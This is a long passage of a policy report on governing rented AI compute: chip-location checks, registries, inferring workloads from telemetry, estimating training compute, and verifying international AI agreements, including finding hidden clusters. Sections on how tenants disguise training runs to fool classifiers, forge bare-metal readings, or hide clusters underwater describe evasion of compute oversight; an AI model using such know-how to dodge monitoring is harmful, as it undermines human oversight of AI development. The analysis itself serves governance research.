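If the lenders sell the 512 servers to ten buyers, the registry needs 4,096 new entries. The chips send no signals while they are in storage or transit, which can take months, and during that time a chip bound for another Finnish data centre can't be distinguished from one bound for China. Some buyers may not be neoclouds, so Nvidia's requirement may not cover them. A registry's rules could make the seller responsible for each chip until the buyer registers it. The lenders would then have a good reason to check their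 buyers, and they probably already have the serial numbers because the chips are their collateral.

Moving servers between nearby halls is a smaller problem, but timing can't reliably detect it. If a neocloud in Johor moves 32 servers to another hall 3 km away, the round trip changes by at most 0.03 milliseconds, far less than ordinary network variation. Attestation gives the same result, and the compute zone changes only if someone edits it. The move may be innocent, but it could breach an authorisation that names a single hall. It could also let the neocloud show inspectors the same servers twice, in one hall on Monday and in the other on Thursday. Inspectors would miss this if they only counted machines, but would catch it by comparing serial numbers.

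None of these methods can detect a change of tenant, because the serial numbers, signatures and reply times stay the same. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its operator gives access to a different customer. If the tenant of 1,000 B200s in Johor changes from an Indonesian bank to a company based in Shanghai, the new tenant gets 36 million TPP, three times the limit in the remote-access rule.

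A registry that listed end users would help only if someone updated it whenever the tenant changed, and on-demand tenants can change by the hour. BIS would need the neocloud's contracts and customer checks to find out about the Shanghai company. The defence bill is also due to include a separate measure, the AI Overwatch Act, with provisions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

### Security, trust, vendor control and cost

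Nvidia has objected to building controls into chips mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a strong argument against letting anyone disable chips remotely, because one stolen key could shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with a smuggler's. It is a much weaker argument against location checks, which need only a signed reply. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

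But Foster wants to go further. He plans to propose next year that each advanced chip should need a licence to operate and have to verify that licence before connecting. Nvidia's objection applies much more directly to that plan. Even a read-only system carries some risk, because a central database showing where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to thieves and spies.

Foreign customers may not want an American company to see how busy their machines are, especially if the data can end up with the US government. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check requires. A narrower tool could send only the chip's identity, a signature and the reply time, and leave data on temperature, utilisation and errors with the operator. An ordinary neocloud with confidentiality clauses in its contracts would find this easier to accept, though it would not satisfy a government that objects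 to American oversight in principle. The open-source agent also helps, because customers can check what it sends.

Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest in running the checks. It sells the chips, holds the keys behind their certificates and decides which neoclouds become official partners. It guarantees minimum revenue for some of them in return for a share of their rental income, so it could lose money by reporting a partner that had broken the rules. Governments could reduce this conflict by running their own landmark servers, or having an independent body do so, and by inspecting a random sample of sites themselves. They would still rely on Nvidia for the certificates. An Nvidia tool also wouldn't cover AMD's or Google's chips, so an international registry would need a common standard.

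The technology itself seems inexpensive. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the methods the Act allows, according to Infobae.

Following up the failures could cost much more. If a daily check covers 100,000 GPUs and 0.1% of them fail to reply for innocent reasons, that creates 100 cases to investigate every day, and BIS is short of staff. It could investigate only chips that haven't replied for two weeks, but that would give a smuggler two weeks to get them out of the country.

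## Inferring what a rented cluster is doing

Location checks don't reveal what a tenant is running on a chip. To find out whether a cluster is training a model, answering requests or simulating the weather, a provider has to use the readings it already collects or install new equipment. The existing readings are probably good enough to identify most large training runs when the tenant isn't hiding anything. They are less reliable when the tenant is disguising its work, and even a small error rate produces many mistakes in a large fleet.

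### What operators record and what they can't see

Bare-metal rental costs an operator some of the records it keeps for billing and maintenance, but not all of them.

| Record | Why the operator keeps it | What it still has under bare-metal rental |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and chip-hours | Billing | Everything |
| Network layout | Assigning machines to customers | Everything |
| Network traffic | Maintenance, and sometimes billing for data that enters or leaves the site | Volumes and timing on the links it runs |
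| Power draw and temperature | Maintenance | Readings for each server |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Finding faults and tuning performance | Usually nothing, unless the tenant shares it |
| Faults | Repairs | Failures that the hardware or the tenant reports |
| Code, data and model settings | It doesn't normally keep these | Nothing |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often already used readings on chips and traffic to understand and improve their service. Customers want such readings too. The ClusterMAX checklist from Nanos and colleagues also covers memory errors and statistics for each job. It includes a measure of how busy a GPU's tensor cores (the parts that multiply matrices) are, which gives a rough estimate of how many operations the chip performs. But the checklist is a standard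 for rating providers, and some smaller providers probably don't meet it.

A tenant can't easily falsify its chip-hours, because the provider counts them. The tenant can change the power and traffic readings only by changing the job. Readings of chip activity are less secure under bare-metal rental, where the tenant controls the software that reports them. The largest tenants often rent this way, so the provider may have the least detail about the most important jobs.

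Confidential computing, available on the H100 and some other recent processors, prevents the operator from reading a tenant's code and data. The operator still knows how many chips the tenant has, how long it keeps them, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them.

### From readings to a label

Workload classification means working out what kind of job is running without looking at its code or data. This works because different kinds of jobs use the hardware differently.

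Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how to change each parameter to improve those predictions, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then applies the changes. In a large cluster, the chips normally exchange results at every step, so traffic rises and falls on all the servers together. This pattern can continue for weeks, with the chips almost constantly busy and little data going to or from the internet.

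Inference runs only the forward pass. Small groups of chips answer requests independently, data flow in and out continuously, and the load tends to follow customers' waking hours. Scientific computing is harder to distinguish from training by traffic and duration alone, because a climate simulation can also keep many chips synchronized for days. Ansari describes how the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulates also helps distinguish AI from other work.

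A correct label can still mislead a regulator. A developer that uses one model to write training data for another is running inference, and the job may keep thousands of chips fully busy for weeks with few outside requests. A classifier should label this job inference, but the EU's guidelines count its compute towards the second model's training total. Reinforcement learning is also hard to label, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts and only some of it learning from them.

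To build a classifier, researchers run jobs whose type they know and record the readings. They cut the recordings into short windows and summarise each one with figures such as average power, how much the power varies and how regularly a pattern repeats. A program then learns which combinations of figures go with which type of job. Many studies use a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that each classify a window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its figures. If 80% of the trees classify the window as training, the program reports a score of about 0.8, and the operator decides how high a score has to be before anyone acts on it.

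Heim and colleagues would combine the score with customer declarations and staff review. In their process, a provider considers only hardware configurations big enough to train a leading model and asks each customer using them to declare what the job is. The classifier then checks the declaration, and staff follow up if the two disagree or the score is close to the cut-off.

### Estimating how many operations a tenant has used

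A provider can estimate the size of a job even if it can't identify the type. Suppose a tenant rents 1,024 H100s for 60 days, or about 1.47 million chip-hours. At 16-bit precision an H100 can perform up to 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the tenant can't have performed more than:

1.47 × 10⁶ × 3.56 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The provider can calculate this maximum from its bills alone. If it assumes 40% utilisation, its best guess falls to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Readings from the chips allow a better estimate. If they show that the tensor cores were active 35% of the time for 45 days and idle for the other 15, the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the maximum.

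The maximum is useful because it applies to any single job the tenant might have run. Without a classifier, the provider can rule out that this tenant reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision on these machines. At 8-bit precision the maximum doubles to just over 10²⁵, but reaching the threshold would mean keeping the chips at 95% of their peak speed for two months, far above what real training achieves. The tenant could still have done other parts of the same job at another provider.

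Even the measured figure is an upper limit on the compute that went into a model, because some of the operations belong to failed experiments or other jobs. The provider also may not know which precision the tenant used. If the provider has no readings of chip activity, it can use power draw instead. But power doesn't rise in proportion to useful work, so the provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

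Assumptions about peak speed also matter. Heim and colleagues write that a developer needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations, but they don't state the peak rate they used. At the H100's 16-bit rate, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

### What the experiments found

Early evidence that workloads can be classified came from MIT's Supercloud dataset, which has readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers built with these data distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. The readings therefore contain a lot of information about a job, but recognising architectures is not quite the same as separating training from inference. Heim and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled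 jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were probably more uniform than a neocloud's.

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises a false alarm. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) came closer to doing so. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia GPU from a laptop chip to the B200.

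Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a random forest of 400 trees, was about 98.2% accurate. It recognised 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. It also worked well on GPU models that were not in its training data. In one comparison they report perfect accuracy on undisguised jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% false-alarm rate because the wrongly flagged jobs were also undisguised, so a provider should plan for the 3% rate.

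All these results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. Rahman and Tajdari consider a tenant that controls its own programs but not the server's operating system. A bare-metal tenant controls both, so it could report false readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. For a company that owns its hardware, Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel for sending them, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. A regulator would need much the same from a bare-metal tenant.

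Measuring power from outside the server avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current millions of times a second. They used 930 five-second recordings from 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. A classifier that always gave the most common answer would have scored 55%.

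The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. During the update, a chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory rather than calculating, so its power briefly dips. Every training recording contained at least one complete update because Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings that made a full step fit into five seconds. Large training runs can have longer steps, so a probe might have to record for longer to catch an update. The inference workloads were also simpler than a real service because the models only processed input text, without generating any.

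*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) tests a method that doesn't rely on trusted readings. A verifier sends the GPU a problem and times the answer, which takes longer if the GPU is busy with something else. Three of the paper's four tests keep different parts of the chip working on puzzles, and all three slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip.

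The fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs those data. If the tenant has moved them elsewhere to make room for a large model, the chip must fetch them over a slower link. In 550 measurements, the difference in response time was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network.

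These tests can detect that a supposedly idle GPU is in use, but Monfared and colleagues ran them only alongside inference, so the results give little evidence about whether the tests can tell if a busy GPU is training. The puzzle tests also slow the tenant's work and use extra power. The memory test uses little power but occupies most of an H100's memory, so it suits a chip its owner has declared idle far better than one a customer is paying for. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate false-alarm or miss rates.

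The largest machine in any of the three 2026 studies had eight GPUs. Training one model on thousands of GPUs might be easier to recognise because the GPUs exchange so much data synchronously, and Rahman and Tajdari found training across several GPUs easier to detect than training on one. But real clusters also have faults, pauses and several jobs running at once, so these results are not a reliable guide to error rates in a commercial fleet.

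### False alarms across a fleet

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a neocloud runs 10,000 jobs in a year, 10 of which its customers should have reported. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, it raises about 100 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 reportable jobs, only one flag in 11 is correct. If it wrongly flags 5%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and only one flag in 51 is correct.

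Checking job size first would reduce the number of false alarms. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips for long enough to matter, and these include the 10 reportable ones, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms among the other 190, so most flags would be correct. But the rate could be higher among large jobs than among all jobs, because months of heavy inference look more like a big training run than an afternoon of video rendering does.

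Rahman and Tajdari's 3% false-positive rate can't be used directly in this calculation, because it applies to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A six-week job contains about 121,000 such windows, so at a 3% rate an innocent job would produce about 3,600 flags. A provider that acted on any single flag would end up investigating everyone.

It could instead flag a job only when most of its windows look like training. If the errors were random, this would remove nearly all the false alarms. They probably aren't random, because an unusual inference job that resembles training for 30 seconds is likely to keep resembling it for six weeks. The false alarm rate per job could therefore be close to zero or close to 3%, and Rahman and Tajdari's results don't show which.

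The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. A large neocloud can manage sending customers a hundred questions a year, but making that many reports to a regulator or suspending that many accounts would drive customers away. A regulator looking for secret training would choose a low cut-off and accept more false alarms, whereas a provider would prefer a high one. Both could use the same classifier if the law specified who sets the cut-off and who pays for the follow-up.

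### When the tenant disguises a job

A tenant can try to make training resemble something else by changing when and how the chips do the work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise. Their classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average when tested on a family it was not trained on, or 92.2% including disguises that exploited knowledge of how it worked. In the hardest of these cases it caught only 43%. After training on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

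Regulators would therefore have to keep updating the classifier and keep its details secret. They would also have to update it when new chips and training methods change the readings, even if no one is trying to evade detection.

Disguising a job also wastes computing power. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A job of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $17.5 million at an illustrative $2.50 an hour. If the same losses applied, the disguised job would cost $7 million to $40 million more and take up to three times as long. That would deter most companies, but not a government or a rich developer with a strong reason to hide. The losses might differ on a large cluster, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured them on a single GPU.

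### Re-running jobs, tapping networks and metering chips

A label like "training" doesn't show which model a tenant trained or whether the tenant followed any rules in training it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines checks that could show this. It addresses a harder problem than a neocloud with a secretive tenant, because the chips belong to a state that wants to deceive the inspectors.

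The most direct check is to re-run part of a declared job. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of its model. An inspector picks two consecutive copies and repeats the training between them, starting from the earlier copy and using the code and data the developer says it used. If the result matches the later copy, that part of the declaration is probably true.

This doesn't require much computing. If a job has 1,000 such stretches, re-running 10 takes 1% of the computing used for the original job. If the developer has lied about 200 stretches, the inspector has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of picking at least one of them. If it has lied about only 20, the chance is about 18%. Even if the developer is honest, a re-run can differ slightly from the original because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors therefore have to allow for small differences, and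 a dishonest developer could try to hide within that allowance. Detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

Inspectors who re-run jobs can check only those that a developer declares. To find others, they could compare the total computation of all declared jobs with an estimate from power meters and other sensors that they control. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 40% utilisation. If the sensors are accurate to within 10%, an undeclared job of 10²⁴ operations could still fall within the margin of error. Inspectors would have to make the sensors more accurate or accept that they can rule out only larger jobs.

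Network taps copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. They would provide much more detail than a power meter. Engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Nobody has yet solved the main analytical problem of proving from the copied data that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

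Chips could also report their own activity. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Nvidia built them for debugging, however, and Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the server can reset or forge them. Ansari describes two sturdier designs. One, from Petrie, would spread small security circuits across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The other design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but a single failure would defeat it, and its effect on speed is unknown.

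These checks are far from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of roughly five to eight years. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

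A neocloud could use simpler versions of these checks sooner because the tenant doesn't own the building. The neocloud can fit its own power sensors and read its own network switches, and the tenant has no physical access to tamper with them. This makes rented compute easier to check than a developer's private data centre, as long as the neocloud is honest. A regulator that doubts the neocloud's honesty may want sensors that the neocloud can't adjust either.

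### What the readings reveal about a tenant

Providers could learn commercially valuable information from a record of chip activity, without reading anyone's code. The record shows when a company starts a large training run, how long it lasts, whether it crashes, and when the company switches its machines to serving customers. A competitor could use this to guess when the company will launch a product. The provider may itself be a competitor, as with SpaceX, which rents a whole site to Anthropic while developing its own models.

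More detailed readings can reveal more than timing. Two papers, one by Rahman and Tajdari and one by Gargiulo and Kulp, cite research that recovered a neural network's design from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructed users' text by tracking which parts of a model were active. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings privacy-preserving, which seems fair for coarse measurements taken once a second but would be harder to defend for a probe that takes ten million a second.

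The simplest protection is to record less. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one measurement in 256, their classifier's accuracy fell by just two percentage points, to about 95%. A sensor limited to that rate would presumably reveal less about the model, although they did not test how much less. The provider could also run the classifier on its own premises, delete the raw readings after a short time and send the regulator only a label and a total. It would have to keep enough evidence for a tenant to challenge a mistake.

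Limiting the checks to very large jobs would also reduce the intrusion into inference, where privacy concerns are greatest because people's own questions pass through the machines. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run. A provider can classify a cluster as running inference without examining individual requests, and a rule could forbid it from examining them.

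Re-running a job and tapping a network are much more intrusive because they expose the model or the data to the machine doing the checking. Baker and colleagues suggest running these checks on small clusters that both sides have inspected and physically secured, so that only the result leaves the cluster. Heim and colleagues rule out giving a cloud provider direct access to a customer's code and data for this purpose.

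Confidential computing could offer a way round the problem, because the same feature that hides a job can also prove facts about it. The chip could sign a statement that the tenant ran a particular safety test and got a particular score, without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues think such proofs are promising but not yet ready for commercial use. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical, because researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection, sometimes cheaply, and Nvidia doesn't claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks. A tenant can't easily carry out a physical attack on a server in someone else's building, so a regulator could trust these proofs more when they come from a tenant than when they come from the server's owner. The tenant has more reason than the regulator to worry about physical attacks, because the neocloud can open the server whenever it likes.

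## Finding undeclared clusters and bringing fleets under an international agreement

All the checks so far apply to clusters that somebody already knows about. A neocloud can fit sensors to its own racks, and an inspector can compare serial numbers at a known address. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would also want to be sure that nobody was running a large cluster somewhere else. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted one or worked out how to police it, and their plans would affect neoclouds in quite different ways.

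### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of breaking an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide this into three tasks:

- keep monitored chips from misuse
- keep new chips from escaping monitoring
- find existing chips that are outside monitoring

A neocloud's tenant might run a forbidden job on declared GPUs, a new neocloud might divert servers on their way to the declared address, and an older one might leave a data hall off its declaration.

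Koopmanschap and Barten think that preventing misuse and tracking new chips stay manageable even if an agreement covers small clusters. If inspectors can't tell what a building's chips are doing, they can have the operator cut the power. This works equally well for 100 chips or 10,000, though covering more sites costs more. New chips are easy to follow because so few companies can make them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Authorities could track each chip from the factory to its rack and halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate. A secret chip factory might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough, but it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

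The search for hidden chips is likely to fail first, because a small cluster produces fewer detectable signs and many more buildings resemble it. Pilz and Heim estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. An inspectorate that visited 20 sites a week would cover about 1,000 a year and need about 29 years to cover 30,000. A hidden cluster might also be in a building that isn't classed as a data centre.

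Better algorithms make this worse. The draft treaty with a limit of 16 H100s comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. This is why the draft also bans research that would greatly reduce the computing needed to train general-purpose AI.

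If authorities track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden ones when countries join the agreement. The hidden stock can't grow after that, and AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years.

### Means of detection and where they weaken

A data centre has to get rid of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten show how its cooling equipment looks more ordinary as the site gets smaller:

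| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What a satellite can see | Who else draws that much power day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
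| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Many mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, based on one program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses is little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single analysis can't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Infrared images can help find large sites, since Scher and colleagues expect those above 10,000 H100-equivalents to have a distinctive heat signature.

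The conversion from power to chips is also rough. Koopmanschap and Barten allow one kilowatt per H100, but a site may need 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per H100 once servers and networking are included. In that case, 10 megawatts would run only 5,000 to 6,700 H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which raises the number of H100-equivalents that 10 megawatts can run.

Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but only on the outside of a building, and a country can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

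Electricity records could reveal a building that draws the same large load at noon and at midnight, but other industries do this too. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. An owner can also generate its own power, and a foreign government needs the local utility's help to see any records. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about very large sites. They suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. They also doubt that large data centres already run on buried power lines, because satellite images would have shown the digging. But they don't rely on power records to find clusters much below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

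Purchase records also work for smaller clusters. They identify the buyer but not always the chips' location, which is unknown for millions of H100-equivalents whose owners are known. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but less dependable for clusters of 100. They also propose that investigators watch repair shops and smuggling networks. They argue that even a secret state programme probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point.

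Inspections work best for confirming a suspicion. Anyone who walks into a large data centre can see what it is, so Scher and colleagues consider inspections very useful for clusters as small as about 100 H100-equivalents, provided the inspectors already know where to look. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty would let members request "challenge inspections" at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

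An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve these inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block one on its own soil. Even so, Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret site depends on how many people know about it, not on what the building looks like. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the site, one with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and one with ten staff has a 10% chance. These odds are illustrative, and a state that punishes informers could push them much lower. Scher and colleagues still rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, because governments would sign such a treaty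 only if many people were already worried about AI. That rating seems optimistic for a cluster this small, since two loyal technicians could run it.

### Data centres under the sea

A state might also hide a cluster on the seabed, where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Companies have already run servers underwater. Microsoft kept 864 in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. A Chinese company, Highlander, now runs commercial modules off Hainan.

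Powering and cooling the cluster would be fairly easy. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which a submarine cable can deliver, and the sea would carry away the heat. The operator would need 75 to 100 pods if each drew 2 megawatts, which is more than any independently verified underwater pod has drawn.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large cluster underwater. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the fault by cleaning or reseating a connector. Underwater, the operator would have to raise the pod or build in a lot of spare equipment.

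Once running, the cluster would be hard to find. In most coastal waters, its heat would disperse before it warmed the surface by more than the natural variation. A listening buoy could pick up the hum of its transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. The hum could also be confused with that of ships and wind farms, which has the same pitch.

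Building and repairing it would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables, and satellites can track these ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could do it, but would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

A lower threshold would make it easier to hide a cluster underwater, because 1,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a single pod. But a cluster that small is already hard to find in an ordinary building on land, so there would be little reason to put it underwater.

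### What would happen to a neocloud with 5,000 GPUs

A commercial neocloud is easy to find because it advertises. Suppose one has 5,000 H100s in a single building and rents them to 40 tenants. The rules that applied to it under an agreement would depend heavily on which proposal governments adopted.

Scher and colleagues would regulate it most closely. Their treaty covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and this one is about 300 times that size. Within 120 days, the host country would have to give a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, the cluster's location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. The country would also have to update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Even broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction. An appendix calls for authorities to be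 monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the tenth day. It allows two years for the smallest clusters, which seems to conflict with the treaty's 120-day deadline.

The neocloud would keep ownership of its chips. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if inspectors could secure them, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities. The draft has no rule for clusters between those sizes. Since it describes moving only the smaller clusters, a neocloud with 5,000 GPUs in one secure building could probably keep them there. If it had spread them over six towns, with about 833 in each, it would probably have to move them all. Tenants would notice little after the move because they already use the machines remotely.

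Tenants would notice the treaty's rules on training. Any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could first examine the code and data. A tenant with 64 H100s would reach that total in less than two days, at the 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume. The treaty would ban runs outright at 10²⁴ operations, which the whole fleet could reach in 2.3 days. For models that existed before the treaty, it would ban further training at 10²³.

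Tenants who only ran existing models could continue running them. The inspectors might slow the links between chips, since training needs far more bandwidth than inference. Slower links would hinder these tenants less than those who wanted to train models or simulate the weather. On-demand rental for training would be difficult, because customers who rent by the hour can't wait for two governments to read their code.

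If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the neocloud would have to switch them off. At an illustrative rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would lose $9 million in rent for each month the chips stayed off.

Baker and colleagues propose ways to verify an agreement and leave its rules to governments. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, for example. They describe six "layers" of verification:

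- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer should eventually be able to check compliance by itself, so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The last three layers could start soonest because they need no new technology.

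Their scheme covers activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, although they say governments might find it practical to start at hundreds of thousands. The neocloud would have to declare its cluster and account for how tenants used it if the lower threshold applied, but the scheme wouldn't cover it at the higher one. No single tenant with 125 GPUs would count as a large user, but the neocloud would still need some information from each of them to show that the 40 jobs weren't parts of a single large job. The cluster could stay where it was, with devices fitted to its network or power supply, and the neocloud's technicians might have to give interviews.

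Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider should be expected to notice a tenant's violation before foreign verifiers do, and to report it. If a neocloud didn't report a violation, that could suggest it was involved.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, Wasil and colleagues' 2024 proposal relies on a chip registry, inspections, financial intelligence, aerial and satellite images, power records and whistleblowers, with no monitoring devices on or around the chips. Harack and colleagues' 2025 proposal includes such devices and also approval before training. Wasil and colleagues' proposal sets no size threshold, so governments would have to decide whether 5,000 GPUs were enough to matter.

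| Would the neocloud have to... | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| declare its fleet? | Yes | Yes, if the threshold is in the thousands of chips | Yes, if the registry covers it |
| admit inspectors? | Yes, continuously | It would mainly have to accept devices and staff interviews | Yes, including at short notice |
| move its chips? | Probably not from one large, secure site | No | No |
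| shut down? | Yes, if nobody can verify what the chips are doing | Perhaps for a time, after a suspicious finding | Not among the measures listed |

None of these three lists customer checks by compute providers as a measure, and only two of the eight proposals do. The omission makes sense under Scher and colleagues' treaty, where inspectors approve each large training run whoever is paying for it. It is a bigger gap in Wasil and colleagues' approach, because a neocloud's tenants could change many times between inspections.

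### Objections and replies

If the neocloud were in Finland, American and Chinese inspectors would work in its building under rules that Finland had little power to change. Scher and colleagues respond that other countries could join the Council and that states have accepted similar intrusions before. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these precedents show only that such measures are possible, not that they would work for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis but acknowledge that concerns about it may stop verification before technical limits do.

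The treaty's last resort is harder to defend. If sanctions and other measures failed, members could launch cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. MIRI replies that states already act against serious threats, and that the treaty would require them to explain their actions, limit the harm and stop once the danger had passed. A strike on a rented data centre would still cut off every other tenant in the building.

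Commercial secrecy is a particular problem for a neocloud because most of the secrets belong to its customers. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors read code and data under supervision, with their access logged, and be forbidden to take storage devices away. These rules protect the files better than they protect information a skilled inspector can remember. Baker and colleagues' jointly secured clusters would be better for customers, but nobody has finished building them, so a treaty signed soon would have to use the more intrusive inspections.

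Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, and propose that governments buy some chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move theirs. A neocloud that borrowed against training contracts would probably need more help than that. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how chips are used, they might relax export bans on whole countries, and chip companies could sell more. Malaysian neoclouds that now need a licence for every Nvidia chip could be among the first to benefit.

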